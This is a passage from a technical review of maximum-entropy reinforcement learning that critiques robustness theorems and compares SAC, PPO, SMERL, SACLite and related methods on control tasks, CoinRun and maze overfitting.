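$$\min_{p'}\mathbb{E}_{p'}\Big[\sum_t r\Big]\ge\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\ln T-\epsilon\big).$$

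In the small problem, the unchanged dynamics use up a budget of $\ln 2$. The corrected bound is 1, exactly what the agent earns.

Part of the theorem still holds after this correction. For a fixed budget, $\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so MaxEnt training on the pessimistic reward still maximizes a valid lower bound on the worst-case return, but the bound is very loose. Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment with discrete states has two actions and receives a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, whichever actions it takes. The smallest budget for which the set contains any dynamics is $100\ln 2$. The set then contains only the training dynamics, so every policy has a worst-case return of 100. The lower bound is also 100 for a uniform policy. The softmax policy from the bandit, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, has 0.111 less entropy per step, or 11.1 less over 100 steps,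 which reduces its lower bound to $100e^{-11.1}$, or about 0.0015.

Lemma 4.3 has a related problem. No probability exceeds 1, so each ratio $p/p'$ is at least $p$, and the ratios for any one action sum to at least 1 over the possible next states. With $n$ actions, every step therefore uses at least $\ln n$ of the budget, even if the adversary changes nothing. Action entropy reaches $\ln n$ only when the policy is uniform. For every other policy, if states are discrete, no dynamics fit within a budget equal to the lemma's minimum, so the adversary's set is empty. The lemma also gives an exact formula for $\epsilon$, but its derivation uses an adversary whose next-state probabilities sum to 1 for every action only if the policy is uniform. The lemma therefore doesn't establish that more entropy gives more protection, although some of the experiments suggest that it does.

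### Which changes the set contains

An example with two routes shows that random actions can still help against this adversary. In training, both routes always lead to the goal. The adversary lowers their chances of success to $x$ and $y$, subject to the budget $\ln(1/x+1/y)\le\epsilon$. If the agent always takes the first route, the adversary uses its whole budget on that route. If the agent chooses by flipping a coin, the adversary does the most damage by splitting its budget equally between the routes.

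| Budget | Worst-case success, always the same route | Worst-case success, coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| $\ln 2$ | 100% | 100% |
| $\ln 3$ | 50% | 67% |
| $\ln 4$ | 33% | 50% |
| $\ln 11$ | 10% | 18% |

The adversary can't close a route completely with any finite budget, because the ratio becomes infinite when a transition that was possible in training becomes impossible. A solid barrier makes such transitions impossible for any policy that sometimes pushes the puck where the barrier will stand. Theorem 4.2 also requires the entropy of the next state to be finite, but simulated physics of this kind is normally deterministic, and a deterministic next state in a continuous space has an entropy of minus infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the pushing robot in the paper's opening example.

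Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the set with a noisier system. States and actions are single numbers between −10 and 10, and the next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the mean of the next state by $\beta$ and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$. According to the paper, this uses $\tfrac12\beta^2+\ln(8\sqrt\pi)+\ln 20$ of the budget per step, so the set covers no shift until the budget exceeds about 5.65. The paper's integral contains two errors in its constant factors. The correct constant is $\ln(2\sqrt{2\pi})+\ln 20$, which lowers the threshold to about 4.61. A shift of 1 then requires a budget of about 5.11.

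The minimum in Lemma 4.3 can't reach even the lower threshold, since the entropy of an action between −10 and 10 can't exceed $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. Including the training dynamics requires an even larger budget, because if the adversary changes nothing, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the cost is $\ln 400\approx 5.99$. With a budget of 5, the set contains noisier dynamics with small shifts but not the dynamics that the agent trained on. Eysenbach and Levine note that without limits on the state, the cost is infinite unless the adversary increases the noise.

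Researchers in robust reinforcement learning usually define the set of dynamics by distance. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the next-state probabilities for each state and action may differ from the estimated ones by at most a fixed amount. Such a set always contains the estimated dynamics, and a designer can see directly what it allows. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that they haven't related their set to the standard ones and that MaxEnt policies may not be robust on the standard sets.

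The pessimistic reward also makes the theorem harder to apply. MaxEnt training isn't robust for the reward it trains on, so someone who wants robustness for $r$ has to train on the pessimistic reward $\bar r$. The division by $T$ makes $\bar r$ very weak compared with the entropy bonus. In an episode of 100 steps, cutting $r$ to a tenth at every step lowers the pessimistic return by only $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, which an extra 0.023 of action entropy per step offsets. In a long task, a policy trained on $\bar r$ will therefore often be close to random.

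Most people train on the ordinary reward, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that this solves a robust problem for a different reward. When the dynamics are equally noisy everywhere, that other reward is proportional to $e^{Tr}$. Over 100 steps, an action with a training reward 0.1 higher has about 22,000 times the reward under the function that the guarantee concerns, which is unlikely to be what the designer wanted. The pessimistic reward can't be computed for the standard pusher task, because the task's rewards are penalties and a negative number has no real logarithm. The experimental results therefore have to be judged without support from the guarantee.

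### Many routes to one goal

The simpler explanation, which needs no theorem, is that the MaxEnt policy spreads its pushes over several routes. If a barrier closes one of two routes, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability still succeeds half the time, while an agent that always takes the same route either always succeeds or always fails, depending on which route is closed. If the barrier is equally likely to close either route, both agents succeed half the time on average. Spreading over routes therefore improves the worst case but not the average, unless the agent can also react to the barrier. Eysenbach and Levine put their barrier across the direct path, where it was most likely to stop a policy with a single efficient route. A barrier off to one side might have stopped some of the MaxEnt policy's pushes and none of the standard policy's.

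The paper gives two accounts of how the MaxEnt and standard policies differed. The main text names soft actor-critic as the MaxEnt method and TD3 as the standard one. TD3 learns a deterministic policy, adds noise to it for exploration, and differs from soft actor-critic in other training details, so that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. According to the appendix, both pusher policies come from the same soft actor-critic code, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for MaxEnt and 0.00001 for "standard RL", chosen specifically to avoid confounding factors. The appendix is more detailed and probably right, in which case the comparison is a good one. It still rests on one barrier and one fixed starting state, with 100 test episodes per method, and the paper doesn't report how many policies of each kind were tested.

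A second comparison uses a robot arm that presses a button, with entropy coefficients of 10 and effectively zero. The main text describes a box that moves closer to the robot or further away, but according to the appendix, the experimenters altered the observations so that the button *appeared* to have moved. If so, the test measures robustness to an error in the button's observed position, not to a change in dynamics. The MaxEnt policy had learned to press the button from a range of arm positions and did better over the ten evaluation episodes, which makes sense if some of those positions work despite the error.

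The most adversarial test involves inserting a peg into a hole. Eysenbach and Levine used an evolutionary search algorithm to find the worst displacement of the hole for each policy separately, so neither policy was tested on a displacement chosen to defeat the other. For small displacements, both succeeded nearly 100% of the time. At 1.5 cm and 2 cm only the MaxEnt policy still solved the task, and beyond that both failed. An episode could last 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in. Random movement near the hole may therefore have worked as a search, much as an agent that can't tell which of two identical-looking rooms it is in can get out by flipping a coin at every step.

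Eysenbach and Levine built a navigation task to test whether adding noise to a standard policy after training helps as much as MaxEnt training. The agent starts near the top left of a two-dimensional area and has to reach the bottom right in 48 steps, with a penalty of 10 for entering certain red regions. The MaxEnt policy moves almost deterministically while passing the red regions and becomes more random in the second half of the episode. At test time, an L-shaped obstacle appears. The standard policy always collides with it. Adding Gaussian noise to the standard policy's actions can get the agent around the obstacle, but also sends it into the red regions. The MaxEnt policy often gets around the obstacle because it has learned to act randomly where mistakes do little harm.

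It is still surprising that randomness at every step can produce different routes, because small random deviations tend to cancel, as they do for the agent that flips coins in a corridor. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained soft actor-critic on another navigation task, with open space between the start and the goal, and nearly all of its trajectories followed a straight line. The entropy coefficient may explain some of the difference between this result and the many routes in the pusher task, since Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only at relatively large coefficients.

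Kumar and colleagues therefore reward different routes directly. Their method, SMERL, gives soft actor-critic an extra input, a label drawn at random for each episode. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent receives a bonus of $\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)$, where $z$ is the label, $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to it in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the uniform probability of drawing it. The bonus is high when the label is easy to predict, so the agent learns a distinct way of doing the task for each label. It receives the bonus only in episodes whose return is close to the best that ordinary soft actor-critic achieved. Without that condition, it could collect the bonus for behaviour that is distinctive but useless.

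The robust set for this method suits the barrier case much better than the set in Theorem 4.2. It contains every altered environment whose best policy is also nearly optimal in the training environment and produces the same trajectories in both environments. If a barrier closes the shortest path but leaves a slightly longer one open, the altered environment is in the set, even though the barrier makes some transitions impossible. The guarantee assumes enough labels to cover all the nearly optimal policies, and nobody knows in advance how many that is.

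Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL with five labels on three simulated bodies: a running "cheetah", a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. At test time they put an obstacle in the way, applied a force to a joint for a few steps, or switched off some motors. SMERL ran each of its five policies for one episode and kept the best. Averaged over three training runs, it did at least as well as soft actor-critic on all three bodies and all three kinds of change. It also did at least as well as a version of soft actor-critic with five labels and the same selection procedure but no diversity bonus, so having five attempts doesn't fully explain SMERL's advantage. At the largest disturbances, all the methods failed in most environments.

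Results for one set of cheetah policies show why the choice among them matters. The numbers are returns, so closer to zero is better:

| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

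Policy 3 is the worst in training and by far the best at a force of 500. Choosing by training return alone would have selected policy 5, which does less than half as well at that force. SMERL finds the better policy by trying them all, so it needs several episodes in the changed environment and a reward signal to compare them. Once it has chosen, it no longer depends on chance to find an open route. A plain MaxEnt policy doesn't need the trial episodes, but it keeps using the blocked routes.

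### Wider experience during training

Acting randomly in training might help an agent cope with heavier limbs or a sudden shove. Knowing alternative routes isn't an obvious remedy for these changes, because they don't close a route. Random actions, however, take the agent into many states that an efficient agent would never see, and it learns what to do there. It can use that experience when a disturbance later pushes it into one of those states. This benefit could remain even if the agent acted deterministically at test time.

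An experiment by Eysenbach and Levine fits this explanation. They left the pusher's table clear but moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps, and they compared policies trained with several entropy coefficients over 100 episodes each. All the policies did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the one with the largest coefficient withstood the larger displacements. Because the method was the same throughout, this is some of their best evidence that entropy itself makes a difference. They take the result as evidence that the coefficient sets the size of the robust set, but wider experience would predict the same result. Testing each policy with its most likely action instead of a sampled one would help to separate the two explanations.

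They also changed the masses of simulated bodies, a standard test for robust reinforcement learning. They compared MaxEnt training with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent against an adversary that interferes with it. With a large entropy coefficient, MaxEnt training was at least competitive with both methods on the cheetah, walker and hopper, over five training runs with 30 test episodes each. That is a good result for a method that doesn't train an adversary. But PR-MDP and NR-MDP were built on DDPG, an older algorithm than the soft actor-critic used for MaxEnt training, so the newer algorithm might explain the result.

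Eysenbach and Levine tested whether larger networks, a second value network, or exploration noise of 1.0 instead of 0.2 would help the competing methods. Mostly these changes didn't help, and the second value network generally made performance worse. However, when the hopper's body was much heavier, PR-MDP with larger networks outperformed every other method. The failure of extra exploration noise suggests that not all randomness gives the agent wider experience. That much noise may disrupt the behaviour the agent is trying to learn, whereas an entropy bonus lets the policy stay precise where precision increases reward.

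The best-known physical demonstration is the Minitaur, a four-legged robot that walked over unfamiliar terrain. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) repeated the terrain tests ten times, and the robot succeeded every time. It also recovered from all ten pushes. But they didn't train a physical robot without the entropy term, so we can't tell from these trials what that term contributed.

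The robot may have been stable for other reasons. Its learned gait had a much wider stance and a lower standing height than the manufacturer's gait, which should make any walker harder to tip over. The reward also penalized rolling to one side and large joint accelerations, and Haarnoja and colleagues had set the motor controllers to keep the legs compliant. A policy trained without an entropy bonus might have learned a similar gait, if it had learned to walk at all.

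In simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO. The Minitaur trained with soft actor-critic withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons for half a second, against 130 newtons for the best PPO policy from 1,000 training trials. But the two algorithms differ in much more than entropy, and the researchers say only that they "suspect" entropy maximization is the cause. They also found that keeping entropy high in training helped the simulated robot avoid settling on a common poor solution, in which it dives forward and falls. So the entropy bonus may have helped mostly by leading training to a good gait in the first place.

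*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) is a cleaner test of what entropy does during training. The researchers used a single algorithm, PPO, to control two chaotic systems: the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. They trained ten policies at each of five levels of entropy bonus, including zero. The bonus shrank steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training, so all the policies had the same objective from then on. At test time the researchers added noise to the agent's observations but did not change the dynamics.

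On the Lorenz system, more entropy early in training reduced the damage from noise at every level tested. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, robustness improved up to an intermediate entropy level and then worsened, particularly at the highest level. Since the entropy bonus had disappeared well before training ended, its benefit must have come through what the network learned. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights, which limit how sharply the action can change when the observation changes slightly. Weight size followed the same pattern as robustness, growing again at the highest entropy level on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system. This is a correlation, but smaller weights could plausibly explain why noisy observations did less harm.

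Their measure of robustness is the rise in cost under noise divided by the cost without noise, and it can mislead in the same way as the generalization gap. If noise raises one policy's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 24, the second counts as more robust because its cost rises by 20% rather than 50%, although it is worse in both conditions. An entropy bonus that made a policy worse at its original task could therefore improve its score. This may happen on tasks that need precise actions, where Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the bonus can make training fail.

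## Precise control: when the entropy bonus produces a worse policy

Zhang and colleagues trained SAC and PPO to fly a quadrotor drone along a simple path by setting the speed of each of its four rotors. SAC always failed, while PPO learned the task from the same starting conditions. SAC learned quickly in an easier version, where it controlled only the thrust and the forward tilt.

This failure occurs on the training task itself, with the rewards and dynamics unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe how the entropy bonus can change which action the agent ranks highest, a more serious problem than the reward lost by acting randomly.

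### How the worse branch gets the higher value

Suppose an agent picks one of two branches and then one of ten actions. In the exact branch, one action earns a reward of 1.0 and the other nine earn nothing. In the easy branch, all ten actions earn 0.8. The best policy picks the exact branch and then the action that earns 1.0.

A MaxEnt agent ranks the branches by soft value, which counts future entropy as well as future reward. The easy branch has a soft value of $0.8+\alpha\ln 10$, because the agent can choose among its ten actions completely at random without losing anything. The exact branch has a soft value of $\alpha\ln(e^{1/\alpha}+9)$. For small $\alpha$ this is almost exactly 1.0, since the agent nearly always takes the one good action and collects almost no entropy. The two are equal at

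$$\alpha=\frac{0.2}{\ln 10}\approx 0.087,$$

and above that coefficient the agent prefers the easy branch.

| Entropy coefficient | Soft value, exact branch | Soft value, easy branch | Chance of taking the exact branch | Expected reward, sampled actions | Reward, most likely actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 85% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 43% | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.26 | 22% | 0.83 | 0.8 |
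| 1 | 2.46 | 3.10 | 34% | 0.60 | 0.8 |

In the bandit, switching off sampling at test time recovers the best arm. Here, it doesn't help once the coefficient exceeds 0.087 (last column), because the most likely first action is wrong.

The easy branch can be the better choice when control is imprecise. Suppose the agent's machinery is unreliable at test time, so that with probability $q$ a random action replaces the one it chose within the branch. The exact branch then yields at most $1-0.9q$ on average, while the easy branch still yields 0.8. When $q$ is above about 0.22, the easy branch is better, so the preference for it that loses reward under precise control now helps the agent.

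### The formal construction

Zhang and colleagues begin with a similar example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

With continuous actions, the width of the usable range replaces the number of usable actions. At a coefficient of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, moving to the good state has a soft value of −0.603 and moving to the bad state −0.304, so the MaxEnt agent prefers the bad state even though it guarantees a loss. The bad state's usable range is ten times as wide and its reward is 2 lower, so the agent prefers it at any coefficient above $2/\ln 10\approx 0.87$. At a coefficient of 1, the exact softmax policy would still choose the good state 43%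 of the time. But SAC's Gaussian policy has only one peak, which in the experiment settled in the middle of the half of the action range that leads to the bad state, while PPO chose the half that leads to the good state.

Their general construction, the entropic bifurcation extension, builds this kind of trap into an existing task. The designer picks a state $s$ and inserts an intermediate state before each state $s'$ that can follow it. In the intermediate state, a range of actions of width $w_1$ leads on to $s'$, and another range of width $w_2$ leads to a dead end with a reward of the designer's choice. If $Q_1$ is the value of going on and $Q_2$ the value of the dead end, the intermediate state has the soft value

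$$V=\alpha\ln\left(w_1e^{Q_1/\alpha}+w_2e^{Q_2/\alpha}\right).$$

An ordinary agent's best policy doesn't change, because the agent goes on to $s'$ as long as $Q_1$ is larger than $Q_2$, and a small extra reward offsets the delay. For a MaxEnt agent, the designer can set $V$ to any number by adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward, which makes poor next states look attractive.

According to the theorem, this can give the MaxEnt-optimal policy any distribution over actions at $s$ without affecting the policy at the task's other states. As a corollary, a designer who does this at every state can reduce the MaxEnt-optimal policy's return to that of the worst policy without changing the best achievable return. These results apply to an agent that has finished learning, so more data or better exploration wouldn't help.

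The theorem as stated is too broad. If every action at $s$ leads to the same next state and the actions differ only in their immediate reward, as in a bandit, the construction raises or lowers all their values equally and the ranking stays the same. The construction can mislead the agent only if different actions lead to different next states. It may also need an enormous range of harmless actions. If $Q_2$ is kept below $Q_1$, each further increase of $\alpha$ in a bad state's soft value requires a range about 2.7 times as wide, and a real motor has a fixed range. The proof shows that soft values can mislead an agent badly, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

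### Six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.2, and PPO, with no entropy bonus, on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying the quadrotor and controlling the four-legged Opencat robot. SAC did better at swinging up and balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and moving a one-legged hopper forward. At the wall, PPO's policy stayed pointed at the obstacle while its randomness shrank, which an entropy bonus might have prevented.

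SAC and PPO differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause. A more informative test used a second critic, trained on the same experience as SAC's but without entropy in its values. In one state, where the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's soft values favoured steering further away, while the plain values favoured braking and steering back, close to what PPO had learned. SAC's own experience was therefore enough to identify a better action, which is evidence against poor exploration as the cause, at least in the few states the paper shows.

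They then built a version of SAC called SAC-AdaEnt, which updates the policy with the plain values wherever the two critics disagree strongly and with the soft values everywhere else. They made the same change to soft Q-learning, another MaxEnt algorithm. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations:

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, coefficient 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
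| SAC, automatic coefficient | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Both algorithms improved on both precise tasks. This is the best evidence that soft values caused the problem, because the rest of each algorithm stayed the same. But the evidence is noisy. If these averages come from five runs each, as in the main comparison, SAC's improvement on the vehicle is only about 1.5 standard errors. Poor tuning also remains a possible explanation, because the paper reports only one fixed coefficient for SAC. In the branch example, a coefficient of 0.05 would have solved the problem without a second critic.

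Zhang and colleagues describe their finding as a trade-off between robustness and optimality, but they measured only optimality. The quadrotor starts each episode with a small disturbance as part of its training task, but they didn't test finished policies under new disturbances or changed dynamics. Their results therefore don't show that SAC gained any robustness along with its lower returns.

### Keeping entropy out of the value estimates

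SAC uses entropy in both the policy update and the value estimates, and only the value estimates cause this misleading effect. The agent in the branch example could keep the bonus in its policy update but rank the branches by expected reward alone. With a coefficient of 0.2, it would take the right action in the exact branch 94% of the time, so that branch would be worth 0.94, more than the easy one. It would prefer the easy branch only above a coefficient of about 0.28, where it misses the right action more than one time in five and the easy branch does give it a higher expected reward.

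Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested this change to SAC under the name SACLite, with nine random seeds per method. One of their tasks is a chain of five positions, where the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. With a fixed coefficient of 0.2, acting randomly earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, for a net gain of about 0.09. SAC learned never to finish, while SACLite learned to reach the end. In a simulated walking task, SAC's two-legged robot did the splits and stayed in place, which lengthened the episode and earned it more entropy reward.

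Across a larger set of tasks, SACLite mostly matched or beat SAC. It did much better at pushing a box with a robot arm and on three of eight tasks from the DeepMind control suite, and about the same on four standard locomotion tasks. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) found large gains from making the same change to a discrete-action version of SAC, tested on 20 Atari games with five seeds. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) also reports that using entropy only in the policy update works well across tasks and is easier to tune.

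Yu and colleagues also tested robustness by training both methods on a navigation task modelled on Eysenbach and Levine's, then adding an L-shaped obstacle at test time. Over 500 episodes with sampled actions, SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68; the maximum without the obstacle is about 10.3. Removing entropy from the value estimates didn't reduce robustness in this test. But they tested only one task, and they didn't include a policy trained without any entropy bonus, so the result doesn't show how much the remaining bonus helped.

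Ignoring future entropy should hurt performance when a disturbance makes precise actions unreliable, because the agent no longer favors states with many acceptable actions. At a coefficient of 0.2, the SACLite version of the branch agent takes the exact branch most of the time. If the machinery then slips 30% of the time, that branch yields at most 0.73, while the easy one still yields 0.8.

### Lowering the coefficient during training

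Another remedy is to use a large entropy bonus early in training and then reduce it. This is based on an older finding that entropy can make a good policy easier to find. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) studied a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. The algorithm calculated exactly how small changes to the policy would affect the return, so it didn't have to discover the rewards by trial and error. Even so, about 25% of random starting policies ended up at the smaller reward.

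The two solutions lay on flat regions of the objective, with a valley of poor policies between them. No small change to the worse solution increased the return, so training stopped there. An entropy bonus smoothed the objective so that a series of small improvements could lead away from that solution. When Ahmed and colleagues added the bonus and gradually reduced it, none of the runs ended at the smaller reward.

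They found a similar effect on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, where they set the policy's randomness directly and evaluated each trained policy with the randomness removed. The more random policies reached final rewards 2 to 8 times those of the least random ones. The more random policies could also learn in larger steps, because the slope of the objective changed less abruptly. The benefit depends on the task, even among robots with similar mechanics, since final rewards on a third robot, HalfCheetah, were about the same at each level of randomness.

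Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found signs of the same smoothing in their flame-front system, but not with the largest entropy bonus. The largest jumps between successive policies during training occurred with that bonus and with no bonus.

Lowering the entropy coefficient during training can keep this early benefit and later remove the misleading effect. In the branch example, the exact branch becomes the better choice again once the coefficient falls below 0.087. But the agent still has to visit that branch often enough to learn that it is better, and a Gaussian policy that has settled on the easy branch may rarely do so. Yu and colleagues' robot was still doing the splits after 2 million steps, although the entropy bonus was very small by then.

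How much robustness is lost when a schedule lowers the entropy bonus depends on where that robustness came from. The policy can keep what the network learned early in training, as Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found with noisy observations, but it loses any robustness that requires random actions at test time if it has become nearly deterministic.

SAC's automatic tuning also tends to lower the coefficient during training, but its target is a chosen entropy, which may not suit the task. The branch agent's entropy averages 0.92 per step at the point where its preference flips, so any higher target leads to a coefficient that favours the wrong branch. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, automatic tuning improved SAC's average score on the vehicle but worsened it on the quadrotor and the hopper.

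### A budget for the whole trajectory

Zhan and colleagues propose setting a target for the total entropy of an episode instead of the average entropy of single steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]=\mathcal{H}_{\text{budget}}.$$

The method trains one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future entropy. The policy update adds the predicted reward to $\alpha$ times the predicted entropy, and the tuning adjusts $\alpha$ until total entropy matches the budget. In ordinary SAC, every change in $\alpha$ also changes the values the critic is trained to predict, a source of instability that separate critics remove.

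Splitting the value into two predictions doesn't remove the misleading effect, because their weighted sum is still the soft value. For the same $\alpha$, the agent in the branch example ranks the two branches as before. A trajectory budget helps only if it leads to a smaller $\alpha$.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method, called DSAC-E, on eight standard simulated control tasks with five seeds each. It matched or beat seven other algorithms on all of them. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, they also added the components one at a time to DSAC-T, a recent variant of SAC:

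| Version | Return on Humanoid |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T with the usual entropy target | 10,829 ± 243 |
| With a target 20 times as negative | 11,455 ± 404 |
| With separate critics as well | 11,786 ± 374 |
| With the trajectory budget as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 ± 280 |

The budget on Humanoid is extremely low, averaging −20 per step for each of the body's 17 action dimensions. A Gaussian policy would need a standard deviation of about $5\times10^{-10}$ to reach that. The tuning would therefore keep pushing $\alpha$ towards zero, and much of the gain may come from switching the entropy bonus off sooner. Zhan and colleagues chose this setting because random actions easily make the body fall over. But a low budget can't explain the result on Ant, a four-legged body, where DSAC-E used the usual target and still raised the return from 7,086 to 8,640.

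They measured returns only under the training conditions, so the loss of robustness is unknown. On Humanoid it could be substantial for any change that calls for random actions at test time, because a policy close to its budget would take almost the same action every time it reached the same state.

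## CoinRun: an entropy bonus tested on unseen levels

CoinRun is a platform game where a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and some obstacles move. The coin is the only reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents do on new levels, and it later became part of Procgen.

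No adversary picks the test levels. They come from the same generator as the training levels, and an agent's score is its average over them. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents completed after 256 million steps of PPO, averaged over five training runs:

| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
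| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

These agents already had an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. At that strength, it clearly doesn't prevent overfitting.

### Why the worst-case theorems don't predict these scores

Eysenbach and Levine's guarantees cover changes in rewards or dynamics. A new CoinRun level changes neither, because the coin is worth the same and the character jumps as before. If the level counts as part of the state, a new level is a region of the same MDP that the agent never visited in training.

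The guarantees depend only on what a policy does in the states it visits. Suppose two agents behave identically on all 500 training levels, but one has learned to jump over obstacles and the other has memorized when to jump on each level. They have the same return and action entropy in training, so the theorems give them the same guarantee, even though the second agent will fail on most new levels.

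Treating a new level as a change in dynamics doesn't help, because a new wall falls outside the robust set, like the barrier in front of the pushing robot. The pessimistic reward also can't be computed, because CoinRun's reward is zero at every step before the agent reaches the coin. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether an entropy bonus helps on new levels.

### Two ways of adding randomness

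Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and varied the randomness in two ways. In one set of runs they changed the coefficient of PPO's entropy bonus. In the other, the environment had a probability $\epsilon$ at each step of replacing the agent's action with a random one. A good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level, so with $\epsilon=0.1$ it would make about 5 to 50 random moves.

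Both methods improved generalization, by similar amounts. Learning was slower with more randomness, so they doubled the training time to 512 million steps. They ran each setting three times and show the training and test scores only as graphs. Their tables cover only the standard agents. Each method helped more than any of the other regularizers they tried, which were dropout, data augmentation, batch normalization and an L2 penalty (a cost on the squared size of the network's weights).

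That ranking isn't entirely fair, since the agents with an L2 penalty trained for only half as long. The runs also appear to share one set of 500 training levels. If so, the spread between them doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of levels. Combining extra randomness with the other regularizers had little success, and Cobbe and colleagues couldn't explain why. They expect the benefit of extra randomness to vary a lot between games and to be smaller in games whose dynamics are already random.

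The similar gains suggest that the MaxEnt objective isn't essential here. Replacing actions at random doesn't reward the agent for being unpredictable, and the agent's own policy can become nearly deterministic. But both methods keep some randomness in the agent's actions during training.

### Agents can memorize levels despite noise

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found that randomness does not prevent memorization, even though a memorized sequence of button presses stops working as soon as one random action moves the character out of place.

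Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The maximum score was 2.1. In some experiments the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes with probability one half. The flips stayed the same every time the agent returned to a given maze, so the agent could learn them only by memorizing that maze. The results below are for the simplest mazes and a convolutional network, and each is an average over the best three agents:

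| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorized the random rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly, even though they sampled their actions throughout training. Zhang and colleagues note that such agents typically have an entropy bonus too, and conclude that this amount of randomness doesn't prevent overfitting. But they didn't vary the bonus, so a larger one might have made a difference.

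They also tried two other kinds of randomness during training. Random starting positions improved scores on new mazes a little, but the agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. Combining random starts with "sticky" actions, where the environment repeats the previous action with 25% probability, gave much the same result.

Adding noise at test time didn't expose the memorization either. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions and random starts, agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. A network that recognizes a maze can identify the agent's position after a random move and continue from there. Resistance to small disturbances on familiar levels is therefore poor evidence that an agent will do well on new ones.

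Training scores on the mazes are also a poor guide to scores on new ones. With 1,000 normal training mazes, a fully connected network and a convolutional one both scored 2.1 in training, but they scored 1.6 and 2.0 respectively on new mazes. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which suits a game where an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

These results are compatible with the CoinRun gains. Random actions can stop an agent from memorizing sequences of actions while still letting it memorize levels, and noisier training may reduce how much it memorizes even when it is able to. Cobbe and colleagues also created a maze game, where agents trained with the usual entropy bonus also overfitted, completing 92% of 1,000 training mazes and 68% of new ones.

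### Entropy bonuses and weight penalties

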